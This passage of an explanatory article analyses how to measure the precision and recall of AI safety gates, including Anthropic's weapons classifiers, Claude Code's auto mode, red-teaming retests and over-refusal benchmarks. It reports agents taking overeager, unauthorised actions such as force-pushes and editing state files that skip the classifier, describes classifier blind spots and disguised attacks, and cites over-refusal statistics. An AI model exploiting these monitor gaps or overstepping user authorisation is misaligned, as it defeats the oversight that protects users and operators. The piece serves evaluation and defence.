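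A precision–recall curve plots precision against recall. A random gate appears as a flat line at the base rate, which shows how rare the hazards are. But a curve drawn from a balanced test is as misleading as a single precision figure from that test, so the operator has to redraw it with the live base rate.

### Low precision does not make a gate useless

A gate with 2% precision can still be worth running. Hazards make up one in 10,000 of all proposals but one in 49 of those the gate rejects. Someone who reviewed only the 4,083 rejections, 0.4% of the traffic, would find 83 of the 100 hazards. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every intrusion alarm is costly when most are false, but ignoring the alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding how to respond.

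The precision a gate needs depends on what happens after a rejection. If a rejection only triggers a closer look, very low precision may be fine. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate of this kind, which Anthropic designed to stop users from tricking Claude into helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A probe that needs little compute scores every exchange using the model's internal activations. When the score is high enough, the system runs a classifier that needs more compute and bases the decision on a weighted combination of both scores.

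In a month-long trial, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system refused 0.05% of queries, so more than 99% of escalations ended without a refusal. Blocking every exchange the probe flagged would have been intolerable, but the probe only sent them to a second stage, which used some computing time and let most of them continue as normal.

Like the first check, a second one multiplies the odds that an alarm is real by its own likelihood ratio. In Axelsson's medical example, a second positive result would raise the chance of illness from 1% to about 50% if the two tests made independent errors. The chance would rise much less if both tests reacted to the same harmless trait.

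Human reviewers also get used to false alarms. Axelsson expected that if few alarms were real, a security officer would learn to ignore them all, even with time to investigate each one. An automatic block does not have this problem, although its users may switch it off.

### How attackers and better models change precision

The base rate depends on who is using the system and what the model proposes, so a gate's precision can change without any change to its code. Take the million proposals with 100 hazards again, and suppose an attacker adds 1,000 hazardous ones. If the gate still catches 83% of all hazards, it now rejects 913 of the 1,100 and raises the same 4,000 false alarms, so its precision rises from 2% to 19%.

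However, attackers usually adapt. If they find a disguise that cuts the gate's recall to 10%, the gate catches only 110 of the 1,100 hazards. Its precision is then 2.7%, close to what it was before the attack, so an operator who tracked only precision would probably not notice that 990 hazards now get through instead of 17.

A better model lowers the gate's precision. If an improved agent proposed only ten hazards in a million actions, the same gate would have a precision of about 0.2%. Almost every alarm would be false, and users might well decide that the gate had gotten worse. Axelsson predicted a similar decline for intrusion detection, because faster computers would produce more log data while the number of intrusions was unlikely to grow as quickly.

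Base rates also differ between users. If half the requests from one account are hazards, 99.5% of this gate's rejections on that account are correct, compared with 2% across ordinary traffic. It therefore makes sense to consider the account as well as the content of the request. Anthropic says it is factoring "a range of account trust signals" into its safeguards for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 as it tries to block fewer legitimate requests.

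### Production figures for Anthropic's classifiers

The original *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested the first version of Anthropic's weapons safeguards on 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which Anthropic describes as not statistically significant. The 0.05% figure for the newer system comes from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. In a shadow deployment, a system normally records its verdicts without enforcing them.

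Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the first figure is an increase in refusals across conversations and the second is the share of queries refused. Cunningham and colleagues also report a production refusal rate of 0.073% for their own implementation of the older design. Compared with that rate, the drop is about a third.

The two accounts also define the 0.05% differently. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the proportion of all queries refused, which makes it a rejection rate. Anthropic's announcement describes it as the refusal rate "on harmless queries", which would make it a false-alarm rate. Either way, it allows a calculation of the highest precision the system could have had, assuming that it caught as many hazards as possible:

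| Base rate | Hazards per million queries | Highest precision if 0.05% is the rejection rate | Highest precision if 0.05% is the false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 100% | 67% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 20% | 17% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 2% | 2% |

Most people never ask a chatbot for help with a weapon of mass destruction, so the lower rows seem more plausible for ordinary traffic, though the true base rate is unknown. If one of those rows is right, at least four in five refusals were false alarms. The system would still have refused only about one harmless query in 2,000, so a gate can have poor precision and bother very few people.

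The figures for Claude Fable 5 are less precise. At launch, Anthropic reported that the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. This figure counts sessions and covers several kinds of safeguard, so it is not comparable with 0.05% of queries. Anthropic estimated that a separate restriction on using Fable 5 to develop frontier language models would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026). It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. If only ten queries in a million broke that rule, at most about 3% of the affected traffic would be correct rejections.

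Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the newest cybersecurity safeguards block 60% fewer false positives than before. If recall stayed the same, a 60% lower false-alarm rate would multiply the likelihood ratio by 2.5 and raise a precision of 2% to about 5%. Part of the reduction comes from a policy change, because users may now ask the model to find software vulnerabilities but not to develop exploits for them.

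Averages like these also hide large differences between kinds of work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests of Fable 5, shows that the share of prompts diverted to a weaker model varied by benchmark and reached 100% on ProgramBench.

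## Testing for missed hazards and false alarms

Every precision figure in the previous section depends on a recall and a false-alarm rate, which testers have to measure. Ordinary traffic contains plenty of harmless proposals but few hazards, so testers have to collect hazards, plant them or make them up. Their choice greatly affects the results. Claude Code's auto mode missed 5.7% of the hazards in one test and 81% in another.

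### Where test hazards come from

The most realistic test hazards are actions that an agent actually attempted. Anthropic collected 52 of these for auto mode, from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. However, such a collection includes only incidents that somebody noticed. If an agent grants a broader permission than it needed and nobody objects, the test will not include that action. A gate may well overlook the same things that people do, so recall on logged incidents is probably higher than recall on all hazards.

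Testers can also plant a hazard in an otherwise normal session, as Anthropic did in its study with paid testers. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, a miss rate of 11%. Planted commands like these over-represent obvious dangers, and a real agent might never propose them.

How testers plant a call can also change the verdict. *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of defences that restrict what agents may do, used the system prompt to make Claude Code's agent propose chosen calls. When the researchers put the same instruction in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call, presumably because the user seemed to be asking for it. The agent also never issued some of the planted calls, so auto mode's score excludes them and covers fewer cases than the other defences' scores.

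A tester can easily generate a thousand synthetic attacks, including disastrous ones, without waiting for real incidents. But these attacks over-represent malicious behavior and the kinds of tricks the generator tends to produce. A gate that stops disguised uploads to an unfamiliar server may still let an agent delete the wrong branch by mistake.

Other testers give an agent reasonable but vague requests. This produces many cases near the boundary of what the user authorised, where a gate's decisions are hardest, and few of the easy cases common in normal use. Small changes in wording can also determine whether the test contains any hazards. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Claude Code took no overeager actions when the prompt spelled out what it was allowed to do. Removing that statement from the same scenarios raised the rate to 17.1%. *SNARE* (2026) searches for harmless-looking tasks that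 provoke overreach, and 19.51% of its tasks did so across a range of agents and models. That figure should not be used as a base rate in Bayes' rule, because the search was designed to make overreach common.

### Anthropic's three test sets

Anthropic evaluated the original version of auto mode on one set of ordinary actions and two sets of hazards. The last column gives approximate 95% confidence intervals, which show how far the true rate could plausibly differ from the measured rate if each case were an independent draw.

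| Test set | Cases | Error | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | False alarms | 0.4% | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Misses | 17% | 8% to 30% |
| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | Misses | 5.7% | 4% to 7% |

The 17% miss rate comes from nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from one in twelve to nearly one in three. Estimating it to within five percentage points would take about 220 cases. Anthropic says the sample is small because Claude has to attempt something dangerous in a real session before anyone can record and label it.

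In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, it accepted "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) as permission for a force-push. In other cases, the user had approved only a similar, earlier action. This may be why auto mode did better on the synthetic leaks, which usually contain no loosely related user remark that could be mistaken for consent.

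The meaning of the 0.4% is less clear. At that rate, auto mode blocked about 40 of the 10,000 calls, and Anthropic does not explain how it established that those 40 were harmless. Someone may have checked each one. But if Anthropic presumed that all of its employees' traffic was harmless, then 0.4% is the rejection rate, and the false-alarm rate is lower. If the 10,000 calls included ten hazards and recall was 83%, about eight of the 40 rejections would have been correct, and the false-alarm rate would be 0.32%. With 48 hazards and the same recall, all 40 rejections could have been correct.

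Assuming that every call is harmless overstates a gate's false-alarm rate, so 0.4% is a reasonable upper estimate for the sampled traffic. However, the 10,000 calls may include file reads and project edits that never go to the classifier. If half the calls were of this kind, the classifier would have rejected 0.8% of the actions it checked.

### AmPermBench and the 81% miss rate

Ji and colleagues' AmPermBench contains 128 ambiguous requests for four routine operations jobs, such as cleaning up branches and restarting services. The requests vary in how precisely the user names the target, how much the action could affect and how risky the setting is. Across the 253 resulting actions, auto mode missed 81.0% of the hazards, with a 95% interval of 73.8% to 87.4%. Its classifier checked 160 of these actions. Among those, it missed 70.3% of the hazards and rejected 31.9% of the harmless actions.

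BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a republished summary of the study, gives the underlying totals, which match the published rates. The split between the first two rows of this table follows from the percentages:

| | Hazards | Hazards missed | Harmless actions | Harmless actions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier judged the action | 91 | 64 | 69 | 22 |
| Project edit, no check | 51 | 51 | 42 | 0 |
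| All actions | 142 | 115 | 111 | 22 |

The end-to-end result combines two failures:

end-to-end recall = share of hazards that reach the gate × recall on those hazards

In this test, 64% of the hazards reached the classifier and it caught 30% of those, so auto mode caught 19% of all hazards. Even if the classifier had caught 83% of the hazards that reached it, auto mode would have missed 47% of the total, because 51 hazards never reached the classifier. The miss rate was highest, at 92.9%, when agents were cleaning up build artifacts. In that job, the agents often lacked the expected command-line tool and edited the project's state files instead.

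The classifier missed 70.3% of the hazards it checked, far outside the 8% to 30% interval from Anthropic's test, and coverage does not explain the gap. The likely reason is that AmPermBench is full of cases that auto mode is known to handle badly, where the user asked for something close to the action but did not clearly authorise it. Ji and colleagues also attribute the difference to the workload and do not regard it as a contradiction. If a fifth of real hazards were as hard to catch as AmPermBench's and the rest as easy as the synthetic leaks, the overall miss rate would be about 19%, close to what Anthropic found.

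On AmPermBench, the classifier rejected 30% of hazards and 32% of harmless actions, so a rejection was no evidence that an action was hazardous. Anthropic's figures gave a likelihood ratio of 208, but Anthropic took its hazards from memorable incidents and its harmless actions from everyday work, most of which is far from hazardous. AmPermBench took both from the same vague requests. The ratio of 208 therefore fairly describes how auto mode performs across a working day, but it is a poor guide to how well auto mode judges close calls.

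### Apollo's retest on held-out attacks

Anthropic tuned auto mode's fast first stage on its set of overeager actions and also used that set to compare designs. The 17% miss rate is probably a little too low as a result, since a developer can fix the specific test cases without improving the gate on similar ones. A held-out set, which the developer never sees, guards against this.

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes a pilot in which the company injected failures of varying severity into real coding sessions. According to Anthropic, Apollo then shared a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo tested the new version on separate attacks that Anthropic had no access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed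 about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught.

Across the shared and held-out sets combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That figure includes attacks Anthropic had worked on, so the held-out result is better evidence that the improvement carries over to new attacks. If the gate had originally missed 12 of every 100 held-out attacks, it would now catch about six of those 12 and newly miss about two of the other 88. Language models can give different verdicts on the same input, so some verdicts would probably have switched even if the gate had stayed the same. But chance alone should move roughly equal numbers in each direction, and about three times as many attacks went from missed to caught as from caught to missed.

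The companies have not published the number of attacks, so readers cannot calculate a confidence interval for either miss rate. Anthropic also warns against treating 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks are more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. A held-out set also does not measure how well the gate would work against someone who studies the new version and adapts to it.

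### High precision with low recall

A gate that is usually right when it rejects an action can still miss most unsafe actions. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan tested DeAction, a guardrail from an earlier project, on OSGuard's 324 computer actions. When DeAction labelled an action unsafe, it was right 82% of the time. But it gave that label to only 21% of the unsafe actions (about 27 of 128), and wrongly to about 3% of the others. At those rates, its precision would drop to about 6% if only 1% of actions were unsafe. The same underlying model with a simpler prompt had a precision of 77% and a recall of 48% on OSGuard.

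DeAction would have blocked many more of the unsafe actions than the 21% it labelled unsafe. OSGuard has a third label, "unrelated", for actions that are off-task but harmless, and a guard that gives this label also blocks the action. The published precision and recall figures imply that DeAction called more than half of the unsafe actions unrelated. It would therefore have blocked roughly three-quarters of them, mostly for the wrong reason, along with enough other actions to bring the total to about 60% of all the actions in the test. An evaluator has to decide whether a gate must also give the right reason for stopping an action, because recall can be very different depending on the choice.

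DeAction scored 84% accuracy on the benchmark its developers built alongside it, but 58% on OSGuard. Part of that drop may come from OSGuard's use of three labels, since the earlier benchmark only separates aligned actions from misaligned ones. Accuracy within OSGuard also varied with the source of the hazards. The strongest guard in the study, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, correctly labelled 83.8% of the actions from a model told to propose something unsafe, but only 50% of the actions an agent took in environments with an added hazard, such as a file that a careless export would overwrite. When it guarded the agent through 45 full tasks of this kind, the number that ended unsafely fell only from 17 to 15.

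### Harmless cases that look dangerous

Ordinary traffic gives a realistic false-alarm rate, but most of it is too easy to show what confuses a gate. Researchers therefore also write harmless cases that resemble hazards. The best-known early set is XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2024 to find chatbots that refuse too much. It has 250 safe prompts, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process, and 200 unsafe prompts. OR-Bench followed with many more prompts, including 600 toxic prompts and a hard subset of about 1,000. Both sets need unsafe prompts because a model that answers everything would get a perfect score on the safe ones.

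Researchers still use both sets, but *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) notes that XSTest may be getting easier for the best models. Newer sets are meant to be harder. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) expands XSTest's approach to 580 prompts and adds multi-turn conversations. *ORFuzz* (2025) reports flaws in earlier sets, based on a user study, and evolves new prompts automatically. Ten models refused an average of 63.56% of its 1,855 test cases. Because the program searched for prompts that trigger refusals, this rate is a poor guide to how often ordinary users would be refused.

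These sets mostly test the model's own refusals, which evaluators have to identify from its text. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) searches for typical refusal phrases, and notes that a safety classifier would not work here because a needless refusal is safe content. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) also counts refusals by their wording, and cautions that these rates do not show whether the remaining answers are helpful. If a separate gate logs its decisions, evaluators can read them from the log instead of inferring them from text.

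Testing an agent's safety gate for false alarms requires harmless actions that look like harmful ones. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents 102 tasks in which a routine command runs a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Auto mode, running with a substitute classifier model from OpenAI, blocked the harmful command in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks and the matching command in 3.9% of the twins. The classifier had little chance of telling them apart because they differed only in code it does not normally see.

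The researchers' own gate, Caper, first runs the command in a sandbox, and then an approver judges it using a report of its effects. Caper blocked 84.3% of the harmful commands and 1.0% of their harmless twins. Without the report, the same approver blocked 61.8% of the twins. The tasks were designed around the weakness that Caper addresses, so its lead over other gates would probably be smaller in ordinary work. Still, the comparison shows that tuning cannot fix a gate that lacks the relevant information, because making it stricter would only block more of both the harmful commands and the twins.

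### When a test finds no misses

Zero errors in a test do not mean that the error rate is zero. If a gate misses hazards at a rate p, the chance of no misses among n independent hazards is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the rule of three:

upper 95% limit on the miss rate ≈ 3 / n

A gate that caught all 185 hazards in the running example could still have a true miss rate as high as 1.6%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 hazards without a miss. If the gate misses one of n hazards, the upper limit on the miss rate rises to about 4.7 / n.

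The rule also applies to false alarms. In Wu and colleagues' test, a guard called Qwen3Guard blocked none of the 102 safe twins, but it blocked none of the dangerous commands either. By this rule, its false-alarm rate on such safe cases is below about 3%. The two-sided Wilson interval that the researchers use has an upper limit of 3.6%.

The n in the formula has to count independent cases. Anthropic reports that none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against its newest models with auto mode on, in a test by an outside firm, Trajectory Labs. The rule of three would put the success rate below 0.4%. However, the 720 attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each. If a scenario that fails once nearly always fails, the other nine runs add almost nothing, and the limit is closer to 3 / 72, or 4.2%. The usual correction is:

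effective number of cases = total runs / (1 + (runs per scenario − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, from 0 for independent runs to 1 for identical ones. At ρ = 0.5, the 720 runs provide as much information as about 131 independent cases, and the limit is 2.3%. Because ρ can't be estimated from a test with no successes, 4.2% is the safer figure to quote. Even 4.2% may be too low if several scenarios use the same trick.

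The zero also provides very little evidence about auto mode itself, because the gate had almost nothing to catch. Without any gate, Anthropic's newest models fell for only 0.09% of the attacks on average, which is less than one in 720.

Anthropic may also have averaged several runs to get the 17%. The miss rate it gives for auto mode's first stage on the 52 overeager actions, 6.6%, doesn't correspond to a whole number of misses, since three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. Averaging smooths out the randomness in the classifier's verdicts, but the sample still contains only 52 incidents.

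### When annotators disagree

Confidence intervals are calculated as if the labels were correct, but people often disagree about labels. In the refund study by Jing and colleagues, the annotators had to discuss 7% of the cases. Suppose four of Anthropic's 52 overeager actions were similarly disputable. Excluding them would lower the miss rate from 17% to 10% if all four were among the nine misses, or raise it to 19% if all four were among the catches. The lower figure seems more likely, because most of the misses depended on whether the user had consented, which reasonable people can disagree about.

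Apollo Research lists questions that its work with Anthropic raised, including what user authorisation means and when a gate should step in. Suppose an agent writes a harmful script and runs it later, and the gate allows the writing but blocks the run. The gate has missed a hazard if the labelling rule requires it to block the writing, but has made no mistake if the rule only requires it to block the run.

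Wrong labels distort recall most when hazards are rare. Suppose the annotators in the running example mistakenly marked 1% of the harmless proposals as hazards. This would add 98 false hazards to the 185 real ones. The gate would reject about 28 of the 98, so its measured recall would fall from 81% to 63% even though the gate itself had not changed. The opposite mistake, marking a tenth of the hazards as harmless, would barely affect this gate's false-alarm rate of 29%. It could matter a lot for a gate with few false alarms, such as auto mode, where a handful of mislabelled hazards would be a sizeable share of the 40 rejections.

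These calculations assume that the annotators and the gate make mistakes independently. If similar models do both jobs, they may overlook the same hazards, and the test will undercount the gate's misses. According to BestHub, Claude Opus labelled AmPermBench's actions and people checked the labels, while auto mode's classifier was also a Claude model. But shared mistakes of this kind would have made auto mode look better, so they cannot explain the 81%.

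Automated scoring rules also produce errors. Wu and colleagues audited the rules of SABER, a benchmark for coding agents, and found that the rules counted a text search for "scp" as running scp, a program that copies files between computers, and counted writing a script as running it. Correcting such errors lowered the share of tasks with a harmful outcome from 16.0% to 14.8% for auto mode and from 9.0% to 6.7% for Caper. The corrections helped Caper more in relative terms, and its developers had found the errors by examining their own runs. To their credit, they published both sets of results.

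Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan had people label every action in OSGuard, using only the information the guard would have. Of the 105 actions from a model told to propose something unsafe, the annotators judged 17 to be off-task but not unsafe. Of the 112 from a model with no such instruction, they judged 19 to be unsafe. Labeling the actions by the model's instructions instead would have made about one label in six wrong in each group.

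## Auditing both rejected and allowed proposals

To measure a gate's error rates on their own traffic, operators have to label some of the gate's past decisions. Rejected proposals never take effect, so nobody sees what they would have done, and people seldom review allowed proposals unless something has gone wrong.

### Selective labels

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave this problem of missing outcomes its name. One of its examples is bail. A court can learn whether a defendant turns up only if the judge releases them. The known outcomes therefore come only from defendants whom judges chose to release, and they are not a random sample.

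*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same problem at a company that wanted to automate small loans. D'Amour could check whether borrowers defaulted on loans that a loan officer had approved but a model would have refused, but there were no repayment records for loans that the officer had refused and the model would have approved.

The same asymmetry affects anyone who wants to replace a gate. A stricter gate is fairly easy to assess, because the current gate allowed the extra proposals that the stricter one would reject, so their consequences are on record. A more lenient gate is much harder to assess. Suppose it would allow 1,000 of the 3,000 proposals that the gate in the running example rejects. Without more evidence, the number of these that would have caused damage could be anything from 0 to 1,000.

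How hard it is to label a rejected proposal depends on how a hazard is defined. If a hazard is a breach of a content policy, a reviewer can label a rejected prompt by reading it, without knowing what would have followed. If a hazard is an action that causes damage, the label depends on what the action would have done if the gate had allowed it. If a hazard is an unauthorised action, a reviewer can usually judge it from the transcript, but may also need to know what a command would have done.

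### Verification bias

Allowed proposals have outcomes, but reviewing few of them creates verification bias, which medical researchers have studied for decades. Doctors usually send patients for a biopsy because a screening test was positive, so they rarely find the cases that the test missed. A study that counts only patients who had biopsies will overestimate the test's recall, which doctors call sensitivity.

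The standard correction, due to Begg and Greenes, scales up what reviewers find in each group to the size of that group. For a gate, it is:

hazards rejected ≈ number rejected × share of reviewed rejections that are hazards

hazards allowed ≈ number allowed × share of reviewed allowed proposals that are hazards

recall ≈ hazards rejected / (hazards rejected + hazards allowed)

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) works through an invented example with 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have the disease. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and 5 of those have the disease. Among patients with biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. Applying the biopsy results to all 500 patients gives about 67 cases with abnormal scans and 50 with normal scans, so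 the corrected recall is 57%.

The bias can be just as large for a gate. If an operator reviewed all 3,000 rejections in the running example but only 400 allowed proposals, it might find 150 hazards among the rejections and 2 among the allowed proposals. Pooling these counts would give a recall of 99%, when the true figure is 81%.

The correction assumes that, within each group, the choice of which proposals to review doesn't depend on whether they are hazards. An operator who reviews allowed proposals mainly after complaints breaks this assumption. Complaints are likely to concern hazards, so applying the hazard rate among reviewed proposals to all 7,000 allowed proposals would make the gate look worse than it is.

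### An audit of 600 proposals

Suppose the operator of the gate in the running example does not know how many hazards there are. The operator has people label random samples of 200 rejected proposals and 400 allowed ones.

| | Total | Reviewed | Hazards found | Estimated hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 3,000 | 200 | 10 (5%) | 150 |
| Allowed | 7,000 | 400 | 2 (0.5%) | 35 |

The estimated precision is 5% and the estimated recall is 150 / 185, or 81%. Both happen to match the true values, but the operator can be much more confident in the precision estimate. Its 95% interval runs from 2.4% to 9%, so at least nine in ten rejections are probably false alarms.

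For 2 hazards in 400, the interval runs from 0.06% to 1.8%, or between 4 and 126 missed hazards among the 7,000 allowed proposals. Even if the estimate of 150 rejected hazards were exactly right, recall could still be anywhere from 54% to 97% after 600 reviews.

Each hazard found among the 400 stands for 17.5 in the whole group, so finding one more or one fewer changes the estimate a lot. The last column below gives the chance of each result if the gate really missed 35 hazards.

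| Hazards found in 400 | Estimated hazards missed | Estimated recall | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 13% |
| 1 | 17.5 | 90% | 27% |
| 2 | 35 | 81% | 28% |
| 3 | 52.5 | 74% | 19% |
| 4 | 70 | 68% | 9% |

About one such audit in eight would find no misses and estimate perfect recall. Cronin and Vickers found a published example, a study of a human papillomavirus test that reported a corrected recall of 100%. Only 122 of its 435 participants had the confirming examination, and none of those with a negative test had the disease. If one of them had, the estimate would have fallen to 70%.

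Precision takes fewer reviews to estimate than recall because hazards are much more common among rejections. Here a reviewer finds one hazard in every 20 rejections and one in every 200 allowed proposals, so finding ten takes about 200 reviews of rejections or 2,000 of allowed proposals.

EU law requires social media platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) argue that platforms should report precision and recall, because a poor filter can still have high accuracy. In their example, a keyword filter achieves nearly 95% accuracy on 1.7 million comments but removes only a third of the toxic ones.

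They set a target of estimating the share of violations among allowed content to within 20% of its true value, with 95% confidence. If p is that share, a random sample needs about:

number of labels ≈ 96 × (1 − p) / p

For their filter, p is 4.1% and reaching the target takes about 2,200 labels. For the running example, p is 0.5% and the formula gives about 19,000 labels, but there are only 7,000 allowed proposals. Adjusting for the limited supply lowers this to about 5,100, which is still most of the allowed proposals. If only one allowed proposal in 10,000 were a hazard, reaching the target would take about 960,000 labels.

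### Sampling where misses are likely

An operator can reduce this review effort by sampling suspicious-looking allowed proposals more heavily, provided it corrects its estimates for the uneven sampling. If the gate scores proposals, the operator can divide the allowed ones into score bands, called strata, and sample each band at a different rate.

The correction weights each reviewed proposal by the inverse of its chance of selection. If πᵢ is the chance that proposal i was picked for review, then:

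estimated recall = (sum of 1/πᵢ over reviewed hazards that the gate rejected) / (sum of 1/πᵢ over all reviewed hazards)

In the simple audit, each rejection had a 1 in 15 chance of being selected, and each allowed proposal had a 1 in 17.5 chance. The formula therefore gives 10 × 15 = 150 rejected hazards and 2 × 17.5 = 35 allowed hazards, as before. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) describes a more general version of this weighted ratio, which approaches the true value as the sample grows.

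Suppose the 700 allowed proposals closest to the threshold contain 28 of the 35 missed hazards. The operator still reviews 400 proposals, but takes 160 from these 700 and 240 from the other 6,300. The standard error of the estimated number of misses falls from about 24 with simple random sampling to about 16. A simple random sample would need about 800 labels to do as well.

A hazard found near the threshold now counts as 4.4 hazards, and one found in the low-scoring group counts as 26. If reviewers find six near the threshold and none in the low-scoring group, the estimate is 26 misses and a recall of 85%. A single hazard in the low-scoring group would double the estimated misses and lower recall to 74%. Skipping that group would save effort, but the audit would then miss the hazards that the gate scored lowest. Actions that bypass the gate have no score, so the audit needs a separate stratum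 for them to measure end-to-end recall.

Wei and colleagues used a separate classifier to sort the comments their filter allowed into strata, and the best choice of strata reduced the number of labels needed by up to half. A poor sorting classifier makes the sampling less efficient but doesn't bias the result, because people still provide the labels. Wei and colleagues recommend strata of equal size and a small pilot sample to find out which strata need more reviews. Stratifying tends to improve estimates of recall more than estimates of precision. In a simulation in *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), it reduced the spread of the recall estimate from 0.034 to 0.014, but reduced the spread of the precision estimate only from 0.045 to 0.036.

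*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) divides cases into strata and gives higher-scoring cases within each stratum a greater chance of being picked. With 100 labels on a handwritten digit dataset where the model was wrong 1% of the time, the squared error of the estimate was about nine times smaller than with random sampling. The gains were much smaller on other datasets. On one breast cancer dataset, sampling by score without strata did slightly worse than random sampling because the scores predicted the model's errors poorly.

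A gate's score may be a poor basis for the strata for the same reason. If a gate misclassifies an old approval as permission with high confidence, it will give the hazardous action a low score, grouping it with thousands of harmless ones. A second model with different weaknesses is probably a better basis, although the two may still miss some of the same hazards.

### Finding out what rejected proposals would have done

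Better sampling does not recover the outcomes of rejected proposals. Operators have four main ways to learn about them.

In shadow mode, the gate enforces nothing, so the operator sees what happens after each proposal the gate would have rejected. Shadow mode assumes that people and agents would make the same proposals if the gate enforced its verdicts. They may not, since a blocked agent looks for another route and a blocked attacker disguises the attack differently. Shadow mode also lets real hazards through, so it is defensible only if the possible damage is small or another gate is still blocking. If another gate is blocking, the selective labels problem returns. D'Amour points out that an operator can run an offline system on past cases, but can observe the consequences of its approvals only where the live system also approved.

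A safer option is to replay rejected actions in a sandbox that copies the real environment and look at the effects. This works well for a command that deletes files, but less well when the damage depends on the outside world, such as what a stranger would do with leaked data. The copy must also resemble the original closely enough. If it lacks a production database, a command that would have destroyed the database looks harmless. Replay also has ethical limits, because the copy may contain private data, and replaying a rejected request for weapons advice would create the dangerous text that the gate was meant to prevent.

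The operator can also release a small random share of rejections and watch what happens. Suppose it classes 1,000 of the 3,000 rejections as low-stakes and releases a random 5% of them. If one of the 50 released proposals causes damage, the operator would estimate that 20 of the 1,000 would have done so, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from almost none to about 100. Because the sample comes only from the low-stakes group, it provides no evidence about the other 2,000 rejections.

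Random release exposes someone to a hazard that the gate would have stopped, so it is acceptable only where the damage would be minor and reversible and the people who might bear it have agreed. Similarly, in medicine, *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that giving every patient the same confirming test may not be ethically appropriate. Attackers could also exploit random release by resubmitting a blocked request. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of release, they would have a better than even chance of getting through within 14 tries. Deciding once for each task, instead of at each attempt, prevents this.

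The remaining method compares reviewers who differ in strictness and needs no deliberate release. Suppose an operator assigns 10,000 requests at random to each of two reviewers. The lenient one rejects 1,000, and 120 of the requests it allows cause damage. The strict one rejects 3,000, and 90 of those it allows cause damage. The strict reviewer's 2,000 extra rejections appear to have prevented 30 incidents, or one for every 67. (With counts this small, the true difference could be close to zero.)

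Lakkaraju and colleagues test an algorithm using differences in reviewers' strictness, a method they call contraction. They start with the cases that the most lenient reviewers allowed, because the outcomes of those cases are known. The algorithm then rejects more of these cases until it is as strict as a stricter reviewer, and the researchers compare how many bad outcomes remain under the algorithm and under that reviewer.

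Comparing the two reviewers requires assigning requests at random, because the results will be misleading if the strict reviewer receives the riskier ones. Treating the 2,000 as simply extra rejections also assumes that the strict reviewer rejects everything the lenient one would, but two people may disagree about which requests are dangerous. The comparison also assumes that reviewers affect outcomes only by approving or rejecting requests. A strict reviewer who writes good advice might prevent damage even on requests they approve.

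Comparing reviewers also does not help with requests that all of them reject. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes treating consistent human decisions as a sign that they are correct. That is reasonable for obvious hazards, but reviewers who share a false belief will also be consistent. Comparing reviewers is ethically better than random release as long as the reviewers already differ in leniency. Appointing a lenient reviewer to collect data raises the same ethical problem as random release.

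### Why appeals misstate precision

Many operators already have data on appeals, but the share of appealed decisions that are overturned is not a reliable measure of a gate's precision, because people who appeal are not a random sample of those affected. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that platforms in the EU overturned about 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users contested internally. The precision of moderation overall could be higher or lower than 70%.

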